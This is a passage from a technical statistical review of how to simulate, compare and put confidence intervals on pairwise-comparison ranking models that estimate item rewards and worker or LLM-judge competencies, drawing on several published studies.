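Their sweep over K shows why it helps to calculate these ratios. The text gives 20,000 workers and 1,000 comparisons, which would leave at least 19,000 workers without any comparisons and would be too few to connect the 2,500 items at the top of the range. The two numbers are probably swapped. If so, each worker makes 20 comparisons throughout, and comparisons per item fall from 800 to 16 as the number of items grows.

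Two values of M combined with two values of N separate the effects. With 100 items:

| Workers | Comparisons | Per item | Per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 25,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 500 | 50 |

The top two rows differ only in the number of comparisons per worker, and the top and bottom rows differ only in the number per item. To study the effect of K by itself, one can multiply K, M and N by the same factor, which leaves both ratios unchanged.

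### Baselines

A joint fit's error is easier to interpret alongside the errors of a pooled fit and a fit that uses the true competencies. Suppose the squared error is 0.080 for the pooled fit, 0.060 for the fit with known competencies, and 0.064 for the joint fit. The joint fit has then achieved 80% of the improvement that knowing the competencies would bring.

The Cramér-Rao bound provides a third reference point. The analyst computes the joint information matrix at the true rewards and competencies, fixes the scale as for the estimates, and inverts the matrix. An error far above the bound may mean that the optimiser stopped early or found a lower peak, or that N is too small for the bound to be attainable. An error below the bound can occur because a prior pulls the estimates towards the true values, or because a bug leaks the true values into the fit.

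### Data from a different model

Simulated data drawn from the fitted model make the estimator look more accurate than it would be on real data, because all the model's assumptions hold exactly. Each worker has one competency, mistakes are independent, and they become rarer at the assumed rate as the gap between the two items' rewards grows.

Burrell and Schoenebeck tested the assumption that real workers' errors are unrelated to the category of the correct answer, and the data contradicted it in all seven datasets. When workers labeled whether an image showed a certain kind of bird, the median worker's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between images with and without the bird. When the correct answers were shuffled at random, the difference was typically 6 points. These workers were labeling images rather than comparing items, but the results suggest that describing each worker with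 one number can leave out a lot. Burrell and Schoenebeck also argue that an algorithm's good results don't validate its model of workers, because those results also depend on other things, such as the choice of test datasets.

Generating some data from other models is therefore worthwhile. To test how the slope model fits data from the flip model, one can set each worker's truthfulness to η = (1 + β)/2, so that the two models nearly agree when the gap between rewards is small. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a worker with β = 0.5 then gets 63% of random pairs right under the slope model and 61% under the flip model. Any large change in the results therefore comes mainly from how workers behave on easy pairs, where the gap is large.

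*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* assumes that judges make independent mistakes and leaves correlated ones to future work. A simulation can easily create correlated mistakes by giving each item a score u_i for a misleading feature, such as length, and having every worker judge r_i + 0.3u_i. If u has the same spread as the rewards and is unrelated to them, the estimates converge to values that correlate at 0.96 with the true rewards. Adding comparisons or workers can't bring the squared error after rescaling below 0.08. With 100 items and perfect workers, sampling error falls to that level after about 2,400 comparisons.

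Workers may also differ in taste. Suppose 70% of them follow one set of rewards and 30% follow another, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The analyst first has to decide which rewards count as the truth, perhaps the majority's or an average. If the fitted rewards follow the majority, a perfectly attentive member of the minority gets a competency of only about 0.5. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) similarly tests Elo scores on simulated workers with several kinds of subjectivity.

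Skill can also vary by topic or question length. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* describes an extension in which judge s has competency exp(α_s + b_s z), where z is the standardised log length of the question. The same formula can generate data for testing the simpler model, in which each judge's competency is constant. If b_s is 0.5, a judge with a competency of 1 on average questions has 1.65 when z is one standard deviation above the mean and 0.61 when it is one below. If every pair of items is compared on a similar mix of questions, this variation mainly makes the estimates less precise. If some items appear mostly on questions that workers judge badly, the estimated gaps between those items shrink.

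### Simulation-based calibration

Some programs return a sample of plausible values, called posterior draws, instead of a single estimate. Simulation-based calibration checks whether those draws have the right distribution. Talts and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Draw the true parameters from the model's own prior.
2. Generate a dataset from them.
3. Run the program and keep L posterior draws of one quantity, such as r_1.
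4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat for many datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, the true value and the L draws all come from the same distribution, given the data. The true value is then equally likely to have any rank from 0 to L, so the histogram of ranks should be flat. A hump in the middle means that the posteriors are too wide on average, and a U shape means that they are too narrow. If the program's estimates are too low, high ranks are too common.

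Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 datasets per bar. With 1,000 datasets and 50 bars, 99% of the bars would fall between roughly 10 and 32 by chance alone, so small faults are hard to see. A plot of the cumulative distribution shows them better. Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other, which also produces spikes at the ends. Keeping only every tenth draw, for example, usually removes these spikes if the chain mixes well enough. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses 1,000 datasets with 500 draws each and checks the parameters one at a time.

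In the slope model, if the priors on rewards and competencies are symmetric around zero, the posterior has two mirror-image peaks. A sampler that gets stuck in one peak will be in the wrong one about half the time. When it is, the true reward of a clearly good item lies above all the draws, and that of a clearly bad item lies below them all. The histogram for r_1 then has spikes at both ends, while the histogram for β_1(r_1 − r_2) can still look flat because that product is the same at both peaks, so both quantities are worth checking.

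This test finds errors in the computation, not in the model, because the data always come from the model being fitted. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) suggests a variation that generates the data from another model and compares how far different fits depart from a flat histogram. BoRaEM, QUITE and the other algorithms described above return single estimates, so there are no draws to rank unless the analyst adds an approximate posterior around the estimates.

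### A complete design

The following design tests a slope fit with 100 items.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Rewards | Standard normal, centred and scaled to a root mean square of 1 |
| Competencies | 80% uniform on [0.5, 1], 15% equal to 0, 5% equal to −1 |
| Workers and comparisons | The four combinations of 100 or 500 workers with 5,000 or 25,000 comparisons |
| Pairs | 99 comparisons that connect all the items, the rest at random |
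| Workloads | Equal, with pairs assigned to workers at random |
| Generators | Slope; flip with η = (1 + β)/2; misleading appeal of 0.3u_i; a 30% minority with different tastes; skill that varies with the question, with b_s normal and a standard deviation of 0.5 |
| Repeats | 200 per generator and combination, with a new truth each time |
| Fits | Pooled; joint, with a standard normal prior on each competency; known competencies, for slope data only |
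| Starting points for the joint fit | All competencies at 0.8, then two more starts with a random fifth of the signs reversed; keep the fit with the highest penalised likelihood |
| Scale and sign | Rewards to a root mean square of 1; competencies with a positive sum |
| Scores | Squared error of rewards and competencies, tau, weighted accuracy, number of failed fits |

The simulation draws a second set of rewards for the minority, with a correlation of 0.5 to the first set, and scores the estimates against the majority's rewards. The design needs 4,000 datasets. With 200 repeats, the average squared error of the reward estimates is precise to within about 1%.

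The small-gap formulas predict these squared errors for the slope data:

| Workers | Comparisons | Pooled | Joint fit | Known competencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.132 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.132 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 25,000 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

The simulated errors should be close to these values but won't match them exactly, because many of the gaps are not small. A pooled error twice as large as predicted would suggest a mistake in the code. A joint-fit error much larger than predicted with 500 workers and 5,000 comparisons would be less surprising, because the formula underestimates the error when each worker makes only ten comparisons.

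## What published simulations found as items, workers and comparisons grew

Four studies tested joint fits on data simulated from the slope model. Their designs differed in the number of comparisons per item and per worker.

| Study | Items | Workers | Comparisons | Per item | Per worker | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* | 10 to 100 | 5 to 20 | 100 to 96,000 | 20 to 2,560 | 20 to 4,800 | 100 |
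| Jin and colleagues | 20 | 9 | 684 to 2,736 | 68 to 274 | 76 to 304 | 100 |
| Shejole and colleagues, more comparisons | 100 | 500 | 2,000 to 100,000 | 40 to 2,000 | 4 to 200 | 10 |
| Shejole and colleagues, more workers | 200 | 500 to 8,000 | 25,000 | 250 | 50 down to 3 | 10 |
| Shejole and colleagues, more items | 50 to 2,500 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 800 down to 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Nordio and colleagues | 40 to 400 | 40 to 400 | 1,600 to 1.6 million | 80 to 8,000 | 40 to 4,000 | Not stated |

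The fifth row again assumes that the study swapped its numbers of workers and comparisons, which the results support. With the printed numbers, only about 24 workers would make more than one comparison. If competencies are uniform on [−1, 1], a single answer from an unknown worker is equally likely to favour either item, so no method could have ranked even 50 items well. But Shejole and colleagues report that joint fits did well with up to about 1,000 items.

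### More comparisons

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* tests whether squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparisons. For each of four sizes, it doubles N six times and fits a line to log squared error against log N over the last five points. A slope of −1 means that 16 times as many comparisons reduce the squared error 16-fold.

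| Items | Judges | Comparisons used for the slope | Slope, rewards | Slope, log competencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 400 to 6,400 | −1.11 | −1.09 |
| 20 | 10 | 800 to 12,800 | −1.04 | −1.22 |
| 50 | 20 | 4,000 to 64,000 | −1.04 | −1.08 |
| 100 | 20 | 6,000 to 96,000 | −1.05 | −1.11 |

All eight slopes are close to −1 but steeper, which the paper attributes to finite samples. If the squared error is a/N plus a term b/N² that matters only when data are scarce, then to produce the steepest slope, −1.22, the second term would have to double the error at 800 comparisons (80 per judge) and add 6% at 12,800. Extrapolating the competency error from 800 comparisons at a 1/N rate would then predict almost twice the actual error at 12,800.

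These results confirm the rate for small panels of judges who each make many comparisons. They don't isolate the effect of adding items or judges, because the numbers of both usually change from one simulation size to the next, and so do the true rewards and competencies. The smallest size also has a wider spread of competencies than the others.

Jin and colleagues measure ranking accuracy instead of squared error. They use 20 items with rewards between 0 and 1, and each crowd has nine workers, three of whom are at least as competent as the other six. The table shows Kendall's tau for two of their nine crowds. All workers in the first crowd have a competency of 2.5, while in the second, three have 10 and six have 0.25, which is close to guessing.

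| Comparisons per worker | Equal crowd, predicted | Equal crowd, pooled | Equal crowd, slope fit | Uneven crowd, pooled | Uneven crowd, slope fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0.83 | 0.820 | 0.807 | 0.712 | 0.882 |
| 152 | 0.89 | 0.882 | 0.880 | 0.812 | 0.934 |
| 228 | 0.92 | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.955 |
| 304 | 0.93 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.879 | 0.964 |

The predictions, which are based on the Fisher information and assume normal errors and evenly spaced rewards, are within about 0.01 of the pooled results. If the rewards were random draws instead, the predicted tau in the first row would be only 0.78, so the rewards were probably evenly spaced. Four times as many comparisons halve the standard error, but here they reduce the shortfall from a perfect tau by a factor of 2.7, from 0.180 to 0.067. This is because evenly spaced items have no near-ties, so most of the wrong orderings disappear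 once the errors are smaller than the spacing.

In the equal crowd, estimating nine competencies barely reduces accuracy. In the uneven crowd, the slope fit does as well with 76 comparisons per worker as the pooled fit does with 304. Interpolating between the published values of tau gives similar ratios for other crowds, which can be compared with the small-gap formula, the mean of β² divided by β̄².

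| Competency of three workers | Competency of the other six | Extra data for pooling, predicted | Extra data for pooling, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 times | About 1.5 times |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.1 times | About 2 times |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.7 times | About 4 times |

The formula works well except in the most uneven crowd, where it underestimates the benefit of the slope fit, probably because the reward gaps are far from small for a worker with a competency of 10.

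Crowd-BT did nearly as well as the slope fit, even though the data were generated from the slope model. Without adversarial workers, its average tau was at most about 0.02 lower. For ranking 20 items, including worker competencies in the model therefore mattered much more than which of the two forms it used.

### Adversarial workers and reversed rankings

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment after making one of the three better workers and two of the other six adversarial. In the uneven crowd with 304 comparisons per worker, tau fell from 0.879 to 0.614 for the pooled fit but stayed at about 0.965 for the slope fit.

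With less data, the slope fit appears to fail completely in occasional runs, which is not apparent from the mean alone. For the crowd with competencies of 5 and 0.25 and 76 comparisons per worker, its mean tau was 0.805 (standard deviation 0.051) without adversaries and 0.709 (standard deviation 0.380) with them. If 94 of the 100 runs with adversaries had worked as before and six had returned the ranking in reverse, the mean would be 0.708 and the standard deviation 0.386. Such reversals are plausible because the algorithm starts with equal positive competencies, so its first step follows the pooled ranking. The pooled fit's tau had a mean of 0.305 and a standard deviation of 0.151 here, so it would sometimes be negative by chance.

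With 152 comparisons per worker, the slope fit's mean tau was 0.877 and its standard deviation only 0.035, so the reversals had apparently stopped. In the sparser setting, a user with a single dataset would have had roughly a 6% chance of a reversed ranking. Reporting the standard deviation alongside the average tau helps reveal this risk.

### Large crowds with few comparisons each

Shejole and colleagues test much larger crowds and run every experiment twice, once with competencies uniform on [−1, 1] and once on [0, 1]. They score only the rankings. They don't state how they drew the rewards, but if the rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and each estimate has an error variance of V, then tau is about

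1 − (2/π) arctan(√V).

The next table combines this with the earlier small-gap formulas for V, with competencies on [0, 1]. These are predictions, not the study's results.

| What grew | Setting | Comparisons per worker | Predicted tau, pooled | Predicted tau, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,000 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Comparisons | 10,000 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Comparisons | 100,000 | 200 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
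| Workers | 500 | 50 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Workers | 8,000 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Items | 50 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Items | 1,000 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Items | 2,500 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the simulations on [0, 1], pooled fits and Rank Centrality ranked items better than the joint fits when comparisons were scarce, and worse when they were plentiful. The crossover calculated from the formulas is about 18 comparisons per worker, or 9,000 in total for this crowd of 500.

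When competencies range over [−1, 1], the same formula applies to the joint fit, because the mean of β² is still 1/3. In pooled fits, however, the adversarial workers cancel out the others. Shejole and colleagues found that methods that don't model competencies performed badly at every sample size from 2,000 to 100,000, while joint fits did much better throughout. For a typical crowd of 500, the formulas predict that even 100,000 comparisons would give a pooled tau of only about 0.3, positive or negative.

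The two sets of runs therefore support opposite advice for sparse data, and which advice to follow depends on how many adversarial workers the analyst expects. Neither set covers a crowd with, say, 5% adversarial workers. In that case, the pooled fit would lose some accuracy but still rank items in roughly the right order.

BoRaEM was also more robust than Crowd-BT with fewer than 4,000 comparisons (eight per worker) on [−1, 1]. On [0, 1], BoRaEM and the gradient-descent slope fit outperformed Crowd-BT up to about 10,000 comparisons. Both had the advantage of fitting the model that generated the data. BoRaEM's prior also shrinks the competencies of workers with few answers, so it's unclear from these runs whether the model or the prior made the difference.

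A ranking can be accurate even when the competency estimates are poor. By the √(2/n) rule, the typical competency error in the first sweep falls from about 0.7 with four comparisons per worker to 0.1 with 200. When each worker makes only a few comparisons, the individual estimates are unreliable, but together they can still improve the ranking.

### More workers, same number of comparisons

In the second sweep, the number of workers grows from 500 to 8,000 while each of the 200 items still has 250 comparisons, so any decline in the joint fit's ranking comes mainly from having less information about each worker.

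When competencies were drawn from [−1, 1], Shejole and colleagues found that every method got worse as workers were added. BoRaEM declined only a little and Crowd-BT much more. The formulas also predict a moderate decline for a joint fit, from a tau of 0.85 to 0.77. Pooled fits get worse for a different reason. The average competency of a larger crowd is usually closer to zero, typically about 0.026 away from it with 500 workers and 0.006 with 8,000.

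When competencies lie in [0, 1], their average stays near 0.5, so theory predicts no change in the pooled fit. The pooled fit should overtake the joint fit at about 1,400 workers if each makes 18 comparisons. The most stable joint fit in these runs was the slope model with normal noise, although the data had logistic noise. The two noise distributions give very similar probabilities at small gaps, so differences in how the algorithms run could easily matter more than whether the model has the correct noise.

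Jin and colleagues kept nine workers but varied the competency of the weaker six. Poor workers did little harm to the slope fit as long as a few good ones answered many questions. With three workers at a competency of 10 and 304 comparisons each, raising the other six from 0.25 to 2.5 increased the slope fit's tau only from 0.964 to 0.972, while the pooled fit's tau rose from 0.879 to 0.959.

### More items

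Two studies seem to disagree about the effect of adding items. Shejole and colleagues found that all methods ranked items less accurately as more were added, and that the joint fits declined noticeably beyond 1,000 items. Nordio and colleagues found that the squared error of QUITE's rewards fell as the number of items grew from 40 to 400.

The difference comes from the number of comparisons. In the first study, the total, N, is fixed, so each item gets fewer comparisons as items are added. In the second, the number of workers equals the number of items, K, and a fixed share of the workers judges each of 10K pairs, so the total is proportional to K². With ten times as many items, each item gets ten times as many comparisons, and in theory the squared error falls to about a tenth. Both findings are consistent with a variance proportional to K/N.

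The formulas predict less accurately how the methods compare when there are many items. They predict a near-tie between pooled and joint fits at 20 comparisons per worker, whatever the number of items, but this prediction relies on measuring workers against accurate rewards. With 2,500 items and only 16 comparisons per item, the rewards are too noisy for that, so the joint fit should do worse than predicted. This may be why Shejole and colleagues saw the joint fits get worse as items were added, even on [0, 1].

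The error levels in the two studies are not comparable either, because their simulated crowds differ greatly. Nordio and colleagues drew rewards from 0 to 1 and competencies from 1 to 20. When two items' rewards differ by the average gap, a worker of average competency picks the better item 97% of the time. If the rewards in Shejole and colleagues' simulations have a standard deviation of 1, a simulated comparison in QUITE carries about ten times as much information about the rewards as one of theirs.

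QUITE's squared error was typically three to five times the Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound, partly because the bound is loose and partly because of how the study aligned the estimates with the true rewards. It set one reference item to its true reward and measured the others relative to it, so the reference item's estimation error affects every other item. This roughly doubles the squared error compared with centring all the rewards. That leaves a factor of about two, so a better algorithm could reduce the error much less than the published ratio suggests.

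### Fewer distinct pairs

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* also tests the effect of spreading a fixed number of comparisons over fewer pairs. It keeps a random connected part of the comparison graph, divides the comparisons evenly among the pairs it kept, refits the model and compares the rewards with those from the full design. The smallest share of pairs, 4.4%, corresponds to a tree, which has just enough pairs to connect all 45 items.

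| Share of pairs kept | Correlation of rewards with the full design | Correlation of ranks with the full design |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 0.613 | 0.613 |
| 8.9% | 0.835 | 0.817 |
| 13.3% | 0.877 | 0.858 |
| 17.8% | 0.896 | 0.872 |
| 26.7% | 0.927 | 0.909 |
| 35.6% | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| 44.4% | 0.884 | 0.887 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra links, as the resistance calculation predicts. In a random tree of 45 items, two items are on average five to seven steps apart, depending on how the tree is generated. The variance of the estimated gap between them is therefore five to seven times that of a complete design with the same number of comparisons. Doubling the number of links reduces this to roughly twice the variance of a complete design, so adding more links can reduce it further by at most about half.

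Above about 18% of pairs, the correlations go up and down without a clear trend. The differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to the particular graphs drawn, so the table doesn't show that 27% of pairs is better than 44%. The reference is also an estimate, so the test measures how stable the ranking is, not how accurate. If the full design has an error, a sparse design that reproduces it scores better than one that avoids it.

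### How much 41 comparisons per item secure

In comparative judgement, a way of marking schoolwork, assessors compare pairs of essays and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into scores. In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) used simulations to study how well one can estimate the reliability of these scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects true differences between items. They recommend 41 comparisons per item, but note that this depends partly on how many items there are and how much they differ.

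With 41 comparisons, the formulas for equally competent workers give each estimate a typical error of about 0.34 and a reliability of about 0.89 if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the error is almost the same but the reliability is only about 0.7, because there is less true variation to detect. The estimated gap between two items has a standard error of nearly 0.5, so many neighbouring items will be ranked in the wrong order.

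The recommendation also doesn't cover the error in estimated competencies, which depends on the number of comparisons per worker. Forty-one comparisons for each of 100 items make 2,050 in total, since each comparison involves two items. Ten assessors would make 205 each, enough to measure their competencies to within about 0.1 to 0.2, whereas 500 crowdworkers would make about four each. If those crowdworkers' competencies were uniformly distributed on [0, 1], a pooled fit would get about as much information from 41 comparisons per item as from ten per item by perfect workers, and the reliability would fall from 0.89 to about 0.7.

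## Putting confidence intervals on rewards and competencies

In a simulation, we can measure how far estimates typically fall from the true values, but with real data those values are unknown and an analyst has to judge the error from one dataset. The usual method is to compute a Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the errors are normally distributed and the standard error is correct, 95% of repeated datasets will give an interval that contains the true value.

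### From the information matrix to an interval

In a joint fit, all the standard errors come from one information matrix for the rewards and the logarithms of the competencies. Suppose worker s compares items i and j, and let x = β_s(r_i − r_j). The comparison adds σ′(x) g gᵀ to the matrix, where the vector g lists how fast x changes with each parameter: β_s for r_i, −β_s for r_j, x for log β_s and zero for everything else. The analyst adds up these contributions, allows only changes that respect the conventions for zero and scale, and inverts the result. The inverse, V, has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, so

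standard error of r̂_i − r̂_j = √(V_ii + V_jj − 2V_ij).

Take three items with fitted rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and two workers with fitted competencies of 2 and 0.5 who each compared every pair 50 times. With the geometric mean of the competencies fixed at 1, the part of V that concerns the rewards is

```
 0.0227  −0.0046  −0.0181
−0.0046   0.0093  −0.0046
−0.0181  −0.0046   0.0227
```

The variance of the gap between the first two items is 0.0227 + 0.0093 + 2 × 0.0046 = 0.041. The standard error is 0.20, and the confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.40. If the analyst had known the competencies, it would run from 0.63 to 1.37. Not knowing them widens the interval by 9% for this gap and by 21% for the gap between the first and last items, because an error in the overall scale has a larger effect on wide gaps.

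Computing the interval for a competency on the log scale and converting back is safer because it keeps both ends positive. For the first worker's competency of 2, this gives an interval from 1.51 to 2.65.

### Why a ranking needs gaps

A ranking depends only on the signs of the gaps between rewards. Each item's reward is relative to the dataset's average, so adding a few weak items raises the rewards of all the other items without changing the gaps between them.

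Intervals for single rewards can also overlap when the order is fairly clear. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* ranks 45 language models using other language models as judges. The top two have rewards of 0.747 (interval 0.597 to 0.897) and 0.637 (0.505 to 0.768). The intervals have a half-width of 0.06 for models with rewards near zero, 0.15 for the best model and 0.21 for the worst. A standard error of 0.032 per model, combined with a scale uncertainty of about 9%, would closely reproduce these half-widths. A scale error multiplies every reward by the same factor, so it can't change the order. If the remaining errors are independent, the gap of 0.11 between the top two has a standard error of about 0.046 and an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.20.

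That interval is valid for a pair chosen in advance. Ten items have 45 gaps, and separate 95% intervals would miss about two of them on average. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) widen the intervals so that they all contain the true gaps at once with the stated probability. They simulate errors from the estimated covariance matrix, record the largest standardised error among all the gaps in each simulation, and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the multiplier in place of 1.96. For ten equally precise, independent estimates, the multiplier is about 3.2.

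These intervals give each item a set of possible ranks. If three of an item's nine rivals are clearly better and four are clearly worse, its rank is between 4 and 6. These sets can be wide. Sargent and colleagues note that in October 2026, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' responses, could have had any rank from 1 to 29.

### Bootstraps and posteriors

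The bootstrap needs no information matrix. It repeatedly draws N records from the dataset with replacement and refits the model. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. Any given record is missing from 37% of resamples, so an item that lost only once is undefeated in that share of them. Without a prior, its estimate in those resamples is infinite.

An analyst can also resample whole workers, as Aczel and colleagues did to test how stable their rankings were. This keeps each worker's answers together, so the intervals account for worker habits that the model leaves out. The method needs a reasonable number of workers. One of their datasets had only five, which allows 126 distinct resamples. Refitting can also be slow. Crowd-BT took about 15 minutes per resample on a dataset of 105,220 comparisons, so Aczel and colleagues used 1,000 resamples for it instead of 10,000.

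A Bayesian analysis takes its interval from the posterior distribution. If the model and prior are right, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average over the prior, but coverage can be higher or lower for a particular item. Suppose rewards have a standard normal prior and the data alone would give a standard error of 0.5. The interval then contains the true reward 97% of the time for an item with a reward of 0, but only 88% of the time for an item with a reward of 2, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

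Aczel and colleagues describe the uncertainty estimates of BBQ, their guessing model, as well calibrated. Their evidence is a simulation with two equally good items, in which each worker answers 50 comparisons by coin toss. Over 10,000 trials, the two items' 99% intervals did not overlap in slightly under 1% of trials for BBQ and Crowd-BT, and in about 0.1% for a Bayesian fit without worker parameters.

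This test is narrow because workers of every quality answer at random when two items are equal, so it can't show whether the intervals account for uncertainty about the workers. A 1% rate of non-overlap also doesn't imply 99% coverage. Correct 99% intervals fail to overlap 1% of the time if the two estimates have exactly opposite errors, but only 0.03% of the time if the errors are independent. The appendix also gives a multiplier of 3.29 for Crowd-BT's 99% intervals, but that is the value for 99.9% intervals, and the correct one is 2.58. BBQ seems to rarely report a difference between equal items, but its coverage for unequal items and for workers is still unknown.

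### The asymptotic normality theorem

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* proves that Wald intervals are valid for the slope model in large samples, under these conditions:

- The numbers of items and judges are fixed, with at least two of each.
- Each comparison is an independent draw of a pair and a judge, and every combination of pair and judge has a positive probability.
- The rewards are not all equal, and every competency is positive.
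- The fit searches a bounded region that has the true values in its interior.

Let θ contain all the rewards and competencies, with the zero and scale fixed by convention. As N grows,

√N(θ̂ − θ) → Normal(0, Σ),

where Σ comes from inverting the average information per comparison. The argument is the standard one for maximum likelihood. At the true values, the gradient of the log-likelihood is a sum of N independent terms with mean zero, so it is approximately normal. Near the peak, the estimation error is this gradient divided by the curvature, which approaches N times the average information. The division works only if the information matrix is invertible. The condition on combinations ensures this, because two judges who both compare a pair with unequal rewards reveal the ratio of their competencies.

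The theorem doesn't cover the case where the number of workers grows with the data, as it usually does on a crowdsourcing platform. The workers' competencies are then incidental parameters, which can bias the reward estimates. Even for a fixed set of workers, the theorem doesn't establish how large N must be. With 100 items and 500 workers, 2,000 comparisons cover less than 0.1% of the about 2.5 million combinations of item pair and worker.

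### Coverage of the joint and pooled fits

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* also measures coverage by simulation, with 500 datasets per setting. The settings range from ten items and five judges to 100 items and 20 judges, with five values of N for each size. The joint fit's 95% intervals for the rewards contain the true values close to 95% of the time in every setting. The pooled fit's coverage is too low and falls further as N grows, because its intervals shrink around biased estimates.

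The settings are favourable to the joint fit because each worker makes at least 320 comparisons on average, and between 2,000 and 10,000 when there are 100 items. The experiment doesn't test crowds whose workers make only a few comparisons each. It also reports no confidence interval coverage for the competencies.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the pooled fit. The true competencies have a geometric mean of 1, whereas the pooled fit sets every competency to 1, and the appendix doesn't describe rescaling the pooled rewards before comparing them with the true rewards. A scale error alone can make coverage fall as data accumulate. If the pooled fit for 100 items got all the proportions right but made every reward 10% too small, coverage for an item with a true reward of 1 would be about 78% at 40,000 comparisons and 24% at 200,000.

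Rescaling wouldn't have fixed the pooled fit, though, because no single factor corrects both small and large gaps. In a large panel with the competencies used for the 100-item simulation, a true gap of 0.5 is estimated as 0.67 and a gap of 3 as 2.16. A rough calculation for such a panel gives an average coverage of about 76% without rescaling and 80% with it, at 200,000 comparisons. So scale would explain a small part of the failure, although its share could be larger in a particular panel of five or 20 judges.

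The same problem affects comparisons of width. On real data, the joint intervals were 13.5% narrower than the pooled ones for the 45 language models, and 5.4% narrower for 20 models from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). But the pooled rewards were also more spread out. The joint intervals were 6% wider in the first dataset and 40% wider in the second when measured as a share of the distance between the best and worst models. Much of the extra width probably comes from uncertainty about the scale, which doesn't affect the ranking.

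### Competencies near zero

The researchers left out one judge of the 45 models because its fitted competency was about zero, which made the interval calculation numerically unstable. The geometric-mean convention has this weakness because the standard error of log β_s is about the standard error of β_s divided by β_s, so it grows without limit as the competency approaches zero.

Suppose 20 judges make 2,000 comparisons each, and each competency has a standard error of 0.03. For a judge with a competency of 0.05, the logarithm of the competency has a standard error of 0.6. Under the convention, one twentieth of this error, or 3%, carries over to the scale of every reward. A judge with a competency of 0.005 adds a scale error of about 30%, even though this judge's answers contain almost no information about the items.

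A true competency of exactly zero also violates the theorem's conditions. About half the time, a negative competency fits such a judge's answers best, and a fit that allows only positive values then pushes the logarithm of the competency towards minus infinity. Under the root-mean-square convention, an analyst can keep the judge and allow negative competencies. The judge then gets an ordinary interval, such as −0.05 to 0.07, which is consistent with random answers.

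### Pairs chosen adaptively

Sites that publicly rank language models use earlier votes to choose new pairs, a case the theorem excludes. A site may favour closely ranked models to settle their order, new models to place them quickly, or strong models to please its users.

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, this would do little harm in large samples. But preferences vary with the prompt, so the model is only an approximation. The ranking can then depend on which pairs users compared, even with unlimited votes, as it can when one model is fitted to pooled votes from workers of unequal competence.

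Sargent and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair. A vote on a pair chosen with probability 0.01 then counts 20 times as much as a vote on a pair chosen with probability 0.2. The weighted votes estimate the Bradley-Terry fit that would result from comparing all pairs equally often.

Such weights increase the variance, and their method, PP-Rank, uses machine judgements to reduce it. Suppose a language-model judge predicts that model A beats model B on 70% of a large set of prompts without human votes. On the prompts with human votes, the judge predicts 68%, but people prefer A only 60% of the time. The judge therefore overestimates A's win rate by 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 62%. PP-Rank applies this correction to the equations for the rewards, and gives the judge's predictions less weight when they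 are less useful.

They tested this on ten language models, with a reward model standing in for the human voters. Each of 1,000 trials had 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 prompts with only machine judgements. The table gives the lowest coverage among the 45 reward gaps, for intervals meant to contain the true gap 90% of the time.

| How the site chose pairs | Votes, unweighted | Votes, weighted | Judge only | PP-Rank |
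|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Mostly close pairs | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 0% | 87% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 0% | 88% |

If all 45 intervals had exactly 90% coverage, chance alone would produce a minimum of about 88%. The unweighted fit does well only under the 2024 rule, which spreads votes almost evenly. When pairs came mostly from the top five, PP-Rank's intervals for the rewards were 19% narrower than those from weighted votes alone. Matching that width with weighted votes alone would take about 50% more votes.

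The method requires the site to keep choosing every pair with at least some minimum probability. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's probability falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can keep the usual 1/√N accuracy, however much output an imperfect judge provides. PP-Rank also does not model individual voters' competencies, so its intervals describe the average preference of whoever votes.

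### Ratings from machine judges alone

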